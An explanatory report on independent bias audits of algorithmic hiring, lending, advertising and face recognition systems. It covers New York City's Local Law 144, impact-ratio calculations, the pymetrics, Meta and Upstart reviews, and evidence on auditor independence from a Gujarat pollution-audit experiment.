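# Independent bias audits of AI systems: who carries them out, what they show, and how they are assured

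## What a bias audit is

In a bias audit, someone other than the maker or user of an AI system examines whether the system's outputs differ between groups of people, and judges the result against stated criteria. The audited systems score, rank or select people, for example by shortlisting job applicants, assessing borrowers, deciding who sees an advertisement or matching faces to photographs. Most of the public evidence concerns hiring tools, because New York City has required yearly audits of them since July 2023. The city was the first jurisdiction to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), an early study of how employers responded to the requirement.

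Bias audits take their name from accounting. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit in any field as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation", usually of whether something complies with standards fixed in advance. Its early example from AI is the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 examination of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica reported bias against defendants of colour. The calculations used in bias audits come from American employment law, in guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978 for employers who screened applicants with tests.

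Larkfield is a résumé screener invented here to illustrate the vocabulary. A software vendor sells it, and a hospital uses it to decide which applicants for nursing jobs get an interview.

### Measured bias and unlawful discrimination

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the hospital, and Larkfield selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. Auditors call that gap bias, and anyone with the same records will measure the same gap. The gap alone does not establish whether the hospital has broken the law, which is for a court or an enforcement agency to decide.

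American law does allow a claim to start from such a gap. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. In *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a report for Courthouse News Service, Knappenberger (2026) describes how a disparate impact case has traditionally proceeded. The applicant shows that a specific practice has caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer replies that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

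An audit of Larkfield would provide evidence only about the disparity. If the screener rejects people without a current nursing licence, the hospital can easily justify that. If it marks down anyone with a two-year break in employment, the hospital will have to explain how a break is relevant to nursing. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights law, states the legal question in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) as "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

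Equal selection rates do not rule out discrimination either. Larkfield hospital could select men and women at the same rate and still reject one applicant because she was pregnant.

Some specialists think "bias" is the wrong word for a bare difference in rates. In the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one commenter objected that the audit proposed in the draft rules "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group" and leaves out validity, meaning whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. The commenter expected the results to be misleading. The point about validity is sound, and it limits what anyone should conclude from a low figure. It is a weaker reason not to calculate the figure, because without it neither the hospital nor the applicants would know there was anything to explain.

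The figure's legal weight depends on the jurisdiction. Under a recent amendment to New York State's human rights law, a practice's adverse effect is enough for a prima facie case regardless of the employer's intent, as Atlas explains in *New York State and City Legislative Update*. A prima facie case is one strong enough that the employer must answer it. The employer must then show that the practice is a business necessity, and JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* adds that this defense fails if a less discriminatory practice would serve the same need.

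### Kinds of audit, and what is not an audit

Practitioners sort audits by the auditor's relation to the product. In a first-party audit, the vendor's own staff examine Larkfield. In a second-party audit, the hospital examines it as a customer, before buying it or during the contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor did not build the tool and does not sell or use it. Only a third-party audit is a bias audit in the strict sense, although companies often use the term for all three. An auditor still counts as a third party if the vendor hires and pays them.

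Verma and colleagues use a simpler distinction between internal audits, done by an organisation's own team, and external ones, done by independent auditors, researchers, civil society groups or public bodies. They say that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits, and that outsiders do not regard them as credible. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, compared the two kinds in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). It said that insiders have better access to the relevant material and that internal methods were more mature at the time. But it also said that people evaluating their own company may be more forgiving, and that pressure to publish can make them less thorough. The agency wanted both kinds, with self-assessment often the starting point for the independent work. On that view, the vendor's internal check of Larkfield is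 useful preparation for an external audit, but the hospital should not treat it as one.

Four other words are easy to confuse:

- **Testing** means running Larkfield on a batch of applications and recording what comes out. Anyone with access can do it, and it produces numbers.
- **An audit** adds an independent person who checks where the numbers came from and judges them against audit criteria, the written requirements for the job.
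- **Certification** is a body's written statement that Larkfield, or the way its vendor manages it, meets a named standard. A customer can rely on the certificate without seeing the evidence.
- **Accreditation** is official recognition that a certification body or laboratory is competent. The accreditor assesses the certifier and never looks at Larkfield.

Auditing differs from testing mostly in its criteria. NTIA observed that audits need criteria for both the subject and the auditor. It also observed that where the field has not agreed on standards, auditors must disclose their scope and method so that others can understand or compare their findings. Two firms could examine Larkfield honestly and disagree because one looked only at sex and the other also looked at race.

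### Selection rate, impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects or recommends. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the group that did best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

For the hospital's 200 applicants the results are as follows.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
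|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of the audits published in New York, uses the same numbers to explain the calculation. Some tools score each applicant but don't select any. For these tools, New York City replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The rates are then divided in the same way.

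The four-fifths rule treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not it is intended. Larkfield's ratio of 0.80 is exactly at the threshold, so its tool passes. If Larkfield had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted on 25 August 1978. It describes how the agencies would "generally" interpret the numbers, with exceptions (EEOC, 1978). A gap smaller than a fifth can still amount to adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not amount to adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

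Both exceptions matter in practice. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, well above 0.8, yet chance would almost never produce such a gap. In the worked example that the city published with its audit rules, the only ratio below 0.8 comes from a very small group. The imaginary tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789, and one more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. Larkfield's result is uncertain too, because with only 100 applicants on each side, a gap of ten or more would arise by chance roughly one time in six.

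The rule is a screening device and differs from the courts' test for discrimination. The EEOC itself has called it "merely a rule of thumb", as quoted by Gerchick and colleagues. Under the 1978 scheme, if the ratio was low, the agencies would regard the procedure as discriminatory unless the employer validated it, for instance with data showing that scores correlate with important elements of job performance. The agencies also looked first at the hiring process as a whole. If the hospital's final hires showed no adverse impact, they would not usually ask about the résumé screen. A bias audit examines the screen by itself, so it can find a disparity that the older approach would have missed.

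The federal agencies are now abandoning the guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Its lawyers objected, Knappenberger reports, that the guidelines create liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent, and push employers towards race-based decisions. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The EEOC has since sent its own rescission to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Disparate impact liability will survive because Congress put it in the statute, as Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out, but employers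 stand to lose the government's own account of how to measure it.

### What New York City requires

Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, requires employers to publish the impact ratio. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. The law sets no minimum impact ratio. Employers need not take any specific action on the results, according to *Automated Employment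 Decision Tools* (2023) by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. The hospital could therefore publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using Larkfield without breaching Local Law 144, though it could still be liable under anti-discrimination law, which the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces. Fines under Local Law 144 run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but the State Comptroller has judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper notes in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

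The duties apply only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city interprets this narrowly, to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the hospital's recruiters treat Larkfield's recommendation as one factor among several of equal weight, no audit is required.

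The city wrote the formula for the impact ratio into its own rules, so the end of the federal guidelines does not affect the calculation. However, Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form larger employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the form, and on 8 December it voted to end the reporting requirement, as the Associated Press reported in *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The city may therefore have to write its own list of categories.

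### The route an audit follows

An audit of Larkfield would begin with the choice of auditor. Either the hospital or the vendor can hire the auditor, but only the hospital is answerable to the city if no audit takes place. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. The city's rules exclude anyone who has helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for or has a financial stake in the hospital or the vendor.

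The auditor then needs access to data. In New York this normally means records of the tool's real use, including the sex, race and ethnicity that applicants reported. Nobody may guess missing details from applicants' names. The vendor can pool records from several customers, and the hospital may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or is using Larkfield for the first time. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, but the summary must explain why and say where the data came from.

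The auditor then calculates the ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two together. The ratios exclude applicants whose sex or race is unknown, but the auditor reports how many there were. Choices at this stage can change the result considerably.

In a fuller audit, the auditor next gives an opinion on whether the evidence meets the criteria. One commenter told NTIA that this opinion should be as close as possible to a yes or no, since auditors might be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance. The agency's own list of audit questions is much broader, covering whether the system is fit for its purpose, whether the data behind it are good enough, and whether someone with sufficient authority reviews it internally. Local Law 144 requires only the figures, so an auditor can satisfy it without giving an opinion on Larkfield.

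Finally, the hospital publishes a summary, which must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants of unknown sex or race, the applicant numbers, rates and ratios for the groups in the calculation, and the date the hospital began using the tool. It can post this information in the employment section of its website or link to another site that has it.

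## Who carries out audits, and what access they get

An auditor working under New York's law can complete the audit from a table of applicants and outcomes, without examining the tool itself. Other auditors have read a vendor's source code, or run its software on photographs the vendor had never seen. This access strongly affects what an auditor can find out about bias, and it depends on who hired the auditor and whether the company had any choice about the audit.

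### Levels of access

Access comes in four broad kinds, which answer different questions about a tool such as Larkfield.

| Access | What an auditor could establish | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome records | Whether Larkfield selected men and women at different rates | What in the résumés produced the gap |
| Querying the system | Whether adding a career break to an otherwise identical résumé lowers its score | How many real applicants this affects |
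| Code and training data | Whether the model uses sex or a close stand-in for it, and whether the vendor's own bias checks work | How the hospital uses the scores |
| Internal documents | Which risks the vendor knew about and which alternatives it rejected | Whether the software does what the documents describe |

Auditors with more intrusive access still need the simpler kinds. An auditor who read all of Larkfield's code but had no outcome records could confirm that the vendor's bias check works but miss that women applying to this hospital do badly. Documents help with every other kind of access, and NTIA wanted auditors to ask whether the developer had kept enough documentation for an evaluator to answer the remaining questions.

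In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that querying a model, which they called black-box access, is not enough for a rigorous audit because the auditor can only guess how the model reaches its outputs. Some bias auditors already had more access by then because a company had agreed to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company but examine safety rather than bias.

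### Commercial audit firms

Vendors and employers hire commercial firms under contracts that set what the firm examines. For a New York audit, the firm usually works from outcome records that the client supplies, and it has little way to find out what the client left out. If Larkfield's vendor pooled records from nine hospitals and omitted a tenth with poor results, the ratios would be correct for the data supplied but misleading about the product.

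Another weakness is that the audited company can control how findings are published. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the consultancy ORCAA's audit of the hiring-software company HireVue as a case where the client managed how the findings reached the public. Companies can also claim the authority of an audit that nobody carried out. The face recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be fully accurate for every demographic group according to a method devised by the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation. That claim did not address the legal complaints about how Clearview had collected its photographs.

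Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early published audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing alone will not produce accountability. It called for specific standards and a regulator to enforce them.

### Academics working by agreement

Pymetrics sells employers a screening service based on twelve short computer games. Typically, 50 to 100 of an employer's high performers play the games first, and pymetrics trains a model to find applicants who play similarly. Before releasing a model, the company tests it on more than 10,000 past players who have reported their sex and race. It says it releases only models with an impact ratio of at least 0.8.

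In March 2020 pymetrics signed a contract with Northeastern University for an audit of that claim. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues describe the terms in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. The company paid through a grant to the university, and the researchers received all the money before they delivered their findings. They could publish any result, favourable or not, but not the company's code, data or internal manuals. If they found a problem, pymetrics had 30 days to fix it before the researchers could discuss it publicly. The researchers did not tell the company in advance which tests they would run.

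The researchers received pymetrics' source code and eight of the working files in which its staff build models. One was a blank template, six came from recent work for clients, and the last came with the full data used to train and test a client's model. The researchers worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided. At the end, they watched an employee build and deploy a model to check that the code they had read was the code the company used.

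The researchers found that the software calculated impact ratios correctly for all seven groups it covered, two by sex and five by race and ethnicity. The models did not take demographic information as an input. The researchers then fed the software data designed to produce a biased model that would pass the test. In every attempt, the software either could not train an acceptable model or trained one that was not biased. They also found that the company's method of filling in missing game scores affected demographic groups differently, though not enough to alter the test results. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

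Outcome records could not have supported most of these findings. They would show that past models had acceptable ratios, but not whether a careless or dishonest employee could get a biased model released.

The scope was narrow, however, partly by agreement. The researchers promised not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of sex and race, such as Black women, which New York now requires audits to cover. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, models customised for particular clients, or the company's yearly checks on models already in use. The audit therefore established that, in the summer of 2020, the standard pre-release test worked as described. It did not cover how the models treated later applicants. Stanford researchers have since used pymetrics data to study hiring algorithms in use.

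At the company's request, the researchers blacked out the part of their report that explains how pymetrics trains its models. They referred readers to a less detailed account in a 2021 conference paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of that paper. It states that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results, and the longer report, which the academics wrote alone, reaches the same verdict. Even so, the shared authorship makes it harder to treat the paper as an outsider's judgement. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* calls the arrangement a "cooperative audit", in which a willing company gives outsiders privileged access to examine it.

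### Government laboratories

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests face recognition software and takes no payment from developers. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily. NIST runs them on government photographs that the developers cannot see, including visa and police pictures, and publishes the results for each named product. Because NIST tests every product on the same photographs, the results can be compared, unlike those of separate audits of hiring tools.

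For years the laboratory did not compare demographic groups at all. Raji and colleagues count this as an audit failure, and credit Gender Shades, a study from the campaigning organisation the Algorithmic Justice League, with prompting the laboratory to start. NIST's report of December 2019 covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. It concentrated on false matches, where the software mistakes two different people for the same person. In one-to-one matching, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. This variation between products showed that large gaps were avoidable.

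NIST now runs the tests continuously. It renamed the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation in 2023, and publishes error rates for individual algorithms by sex, age and region of birth. A buyer can therefore compare current products instead of relying on the 2019 averages.

NIST does not examine the training data, so it can measure a gap but not establish its cause. It also tests the software rather than any particular use of it. A police force may have worse cameras than a visa office, and it chooses how similar two faces must be before the system reports a match.

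### Regulators

A regulator can demand access that other auditors have to negotiate. For example, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development investigated housing advertisements on Facebook and issued a formal charge of discrimination, which led to the Justice Department's case against Facebook's owner, Meta.

Often, though, the regulator makes the company do the testing. In 2020 the CFPB, the federal agency that supervises consumer finance, set conditions for Upstart, a company whose software assesses borrowers for banks. Upstart had to notify the agency before making significant changes to its model, and supply technical documentation. It also had to test periodically for adverse impact and for accuracy by group, look into less discriminatory models, and send the agency the results. This gave the CFPB far more information than an outsider could get, but the agency still relied on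 Upstart's calculations unless it repeated them.

Few agencies have the staff to do that routinely. Raji and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices, has largely relied on companies' own benchmarks for AI products, with limited data from past patients. A bill introduced in Congress in 2022 proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, partly to fill this gap.

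### The reviewer of Meta's advertising settlement

Some auditors are appointed because of a legal dispute. According to the Justice Department's case page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on legally protected characteristics to determine which users received housing advertisements. In a settlement approved by a court in June 2022, Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, software meant to make the audience that saw an advertisement more closely match the audience eligible to see it. Meta later extended the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not cover.

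The settlement defines "variance" as the difference between the two audiences. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 58% of the impressions (the times the advertisement is shown), the variance for sex is 8%. Meta had to keep the variance to 10% or less for an agreed share of its housing advertisements, and to 5% or less for a smaller share.

Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse as reviewer, and the government consented. The Justice Department said that Meta had to provide any information needed to verify compliance, and that the court would settle disputes. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) relied on totals for each advertisement because records of individual impressions were not available. To examine the earlier steps of the calculation, Guidehouse created an artificial dataset of 10 million combinations of surname and area. The published results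 cover May to August 2024, for advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

| Measure | Required share of advertisements | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race, variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race, variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse also checked whether flaws in the data could have made Meta's results look better than they were, by counting every advertisement with doubtful data as a failure. This lowered the third figure in the table from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target.

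The race figures are based on estimates because Meta does not record its users' race. It infers race from surname and neighbourhood, and assigns a person to a group when the estimated probability reaches 50%. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to this cut-off, but accepted the cut-off as consistent with normal practice.

A more serious limitation is that Guidehouse's task was to verify the agreed measures, not to assess whether they were good ones. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, object that the settlement counts impressions instead of how many different people were reached. They add that Meta could meet the targets by showing housing advertisements to fewer people overall, or by applying the system only to small advertisers.

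### The monitor of Upstart

The review of Upstart came from a private agreement, with no court involved. Upstart's model factors in where an applicant went to college. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart charged graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but in December it signed the *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organisation. They appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as monitor, and the firm brought in a machine learning company and a statistician.

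Upstart paid for the review, up to a limit of $1.75 million, and the fee could not depend on the findings. Upstart had to supply the data the monitor needed, but could withhold source code and other sensitive technical detail. The monitor had the final say over its reports, except that it could not publish how Upstart had performed on any particular test. In return for the review, the two organisations promised not to sue Upstart over lending discrimination while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, they could end the agreement and sue.

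Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) gave the first test results. The monitor used applications from the first three months of 2021, and Upstart itself estimated applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. The monitor excluded people who did not meet the basic criteria of any of Upstart's partner banks, because Upstart's model had not assessed them. Black applicants' approval rate was less than 0.90 of the rate for white applicants, though the public report does not give the ratio. The monitor chose 0.90 as its threshold, instead of the 0.80 used in employment, partly because it is easier to adjust an automated lending model and predict the effects than to redesign a typical hiring test. Under the monitor's method, a ratio below the threshold triggered a search for a model that would predict repayment about as well with a smaller disparity,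 but it did not prove a violation.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes that search. The monitor generated many alternative models, discarded most of them, and examined two closely on a random sample of 100,000 applicants. It used a larger group to estimate the effect on lenders' profits.

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
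|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Increase in prediction error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Change in loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for a less discriminatory model. Upstart estimates a model's error by repeatedly training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest, and the estimate varies with how the data is split. The monitor calculated that the average error had about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the reported figure, and reasoned that Upstart had accepted this much uncertainty when it adopted the model. The monitor would therefore recommend any less discriminatory model whose error fell within that range, which included Model 2 but not Model 4.

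Upstart instead compares the accuracy of both models on the same parts of the data. Data that is hard for one model to predict is usually hard for the other too, so much of the variation cancels out and the test can detect a small but consistent disadvantage. An alternative can therefore fail even if it is only slightly less accurate. Upstart argued that it could not accept even a small loss of accuracy, because the lenders and investors who supply its capital are highly sensitive to accuracy.

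Upstart's method is better for finding which of two models is more accurate, but it does not settle the monitor's question, which was whether the difference is large enough to matter to the business. The evidence on that was mixed. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from the period used to build them, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The monitor was cautious about this result because the alternative had been designed using some information from the later loans. But a 3.6% fall in expected profit is not trivial, though that estimate assumes that the existing model's predictions are correct.

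The monitor never formally recommended Model 2, because Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. By the time of the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's other proposals, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. But it planned to use its newest method of reducing disparities only below 0.80, citing the cost. Neither side had persuaded the other on the disputed standard, and the monitor acknowledged that a court might agree with Upstart. The monitor also warned that if an alternative has to match the existing model exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one, however elaborate their testing.

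### Outsiders without the company's consent

Journalists and academics had exposed bias in Meta's advertising system before the government sued, and an advocacy group's report led to the review of Upstart. The companies do not hire these investigators or approve their questions, and the investigators can publish what they like. Raji and colleagues note that, by convention, such work does not count as an audit because no one has engaged the investigators to check a system against agreed standards. Raji and colleagues still credit outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic bias, and with prompting lawsuits, congressional hearings and the withdrawal or redesign of products.

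Outsiders generally have to work with public records or with whatever the system shows an ordinary user. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) reports that some companies have used anti-hacking laws or civil suits to stop investigators from gathering data. The article describes a plan by Deborah Raji, the lead author of *Outsider Oversight*, for a national incident reporting system, a board to certify auditors, and access to company data arranged by a regulator such as the FTC. Certified auditors could then examine a system without the company's agreement.

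Without such access, an outsider's finding is hard to confirm, and the company can easily dispute it. The Upstart review did not resolve the argument that prompted it, even though Relman Colfax had much fuller data than the Student Borrower Protection Center. Relman Colfax used a different method and took no position on whether the group's original findings were right.

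## What makes an auditor independent

An auditee usually chooses its own auditor and pays the fee. An auditor who reports bad results may lose that client and put off others, so a reputation for leniency can be good for business. Accountants, credit rating agencies and food safety auditors face the same conflict of interest.

Some AI companies, including pymetrics and Upstart, have agreed to payment terms that make their auditors less financially dependent on them. Individual cases cannot show whether such terms make auditors more honest. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

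### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. To keep the firms honest, the state recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the reports unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

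*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories and randomly assigned each an auditor it had to use. A central fund paid these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

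The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers measured pollution at a sample of factories in both groups, so the researchers could compare the engineers' readings with the auditors'.

| Share of readings | Factory chose its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
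| Within the legal limit, according to engineers | about 56% | about 62% |
| Airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

Auditors chosen by the factories overstated compliance by 29 percentage points, compared with about 5 for assigned auditors. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked less suspicious than very low ones. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they too reported more pollution at the factories the researchers assigned to them than at the factories that chose them. The difference therefore cannot be due to better auditors joining the new scheme.

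The factories with assigned auditors later cut their emissions by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, a research network that the experiment's authors belong to. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Checks have less effect on an auditor who needs the factory to hire them again. A higher fee achieves little if nobody checks the work, because the factory can still pay the auditor on the side. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring. A government that copied only one of the changes might not get the same result.

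### How far the result applies to AI

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* suggests that similar reforms, adapted to local institutions, would probably work in other audit markets. But Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or even to environmental rules in other countries, and their caution seems right for AI.

One difference is that an audit of Larkfield would be harder to check. The engineers in Gujarat could take their own sample from the same chimney. Someone checking an audit of Larkfield would have to go back to the hospitals' records, because the table of applicants the auditor used might be incomplete.

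The penalties differ too. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories at least once in the year before the experiment, so a factory had good reason to want a false report, and to clean up once the reports became accurate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer gains less from a false report. An employer can also avoid embarrassment more easily, for example by deciding that the law does not cover its tool. Employers would have more reason to want a false report if the law set a minimum ratio.

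Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat's auditors all measured the same few pollutants by standard methods, so one firm could replace another. Bias auditors have different methods and specialisms, and a vendor would have to open confidential records to a firm it had not chosen. A central fund is easier to imagine. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 813* (2026), reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for the outside evaluators of advanced AI models. The proposal concerned catastrophic risks, but the same kind of fund could pay for bias audits.

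The Gujarat study's findings about the system before the reform apply most directly to AI. Certification, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not produce honest reports while factories chose their auditors and nobody repeated the measurements. Laws on AI auditors rely mainly on similar rules. The Gujarat data do not show whether AI auditors falsify their results, or how many do.

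### How auditors in New York dealt with their clients

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with Local Law 144 (*Auditing Work*, 2024). Most came from firms that audited hiring tools or prepared clients for an audit. Many said they had audited companies they already had a relationship with.

The firms sold four kinds of service: preparing a company for an audit, carrying out the audit, advising on how to fix problems, and certifying that someone else had done an audit properly. Some firms offered several of these. Two interviewees said that broader advice on responsible AI paid better than audits, which a client needs at most once a year. A firm that sells both could lose much more than the audit fee by upsetting a client.

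The interviewees disagreed about whether it was a problem for auditors to advise the clients they audit. One, from a law firm, saw no conflict between advising a client and auditing it independently. Two others thought an auditor should assess a system and give no advice, so they did not call themselves auditors. Another two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law of 2002, bars the auditors of a company's accounts from selling it certain other services.

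One auditor argued for closer ties, saying clients needed better data practices before a good audit was possible. That is a fair point about preparation, but a different firm could help with it. A hospital could hire one company to organise its applicant records and another to audit Larkfield.

Some employers had another department of their own organisation carry out the audit, reasoning that this made it independent. The city's rules exclude anyone who works for the employer during the audit, so these audits appear to have broken them. Groves and colleagues conclude that the law does not clearly define an independent auditor. Their criticism is stronger on paid advice, which the definition does not mention, than on in-house audits, where the definition is clear enough but enforcement is weak.

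Auditors also depended on clients and vendors for data. Vendors were reluctant to release it, and non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors sometimes blocked access. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Another said some clients handed over little at first and gave full access only after early results pointed to a problem. The city's guidance barely covered how to choose a sample. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that their own firm would not do this.

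Auditors were also tempted to use guesses when information about applicants was missing, because an auditor who refused might have no audit to sell. Interviewees reported that auditors often guessed race and sex from names, although the city forbids it. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

The interviews cover only the law's first seven months and include only the people who agreed to talk, out of 42 invitations. People are also unlikely to admit to a researcher that they distorted a result. The interviews are therefore better evidence of where the pressure on auditors comes from than of how often they give in to it.

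### Four sets of rules

New York City defines an independent auditor as one who is capable of objective and impartial judgement and has none of the ties to the tool, employer or vendor that the city lists as disqualifying.

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit checks whether they have met their duties under the act, including the duty to assess risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. It is much broader than a bias audit, but the act's independence rules are more detailed than New York's.

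California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register and a code of conduct (final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 creates an optional state designation for auditors with particular expertise (final text in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026).

| | New York City | Digital Services Act | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays the auditor | Allowed | Required | Allowed, if reasonable | Allowed, at market rates |
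| Fee depends on the result | No specific rule | Banned | No specific rule | Banned |
| Financial stake in the auditee | Banned | Banned as a conflict of interest | Banned if likely to impair independence | Auditor must manage conflicts |
| Auditing one's own work | Banned for anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool | No separate rule | Banned | No specific rule |
| Selling other services | No specific rule | Banned for 12 months before and after, if related to the subject of the audit | No specific rule | No specific rule |
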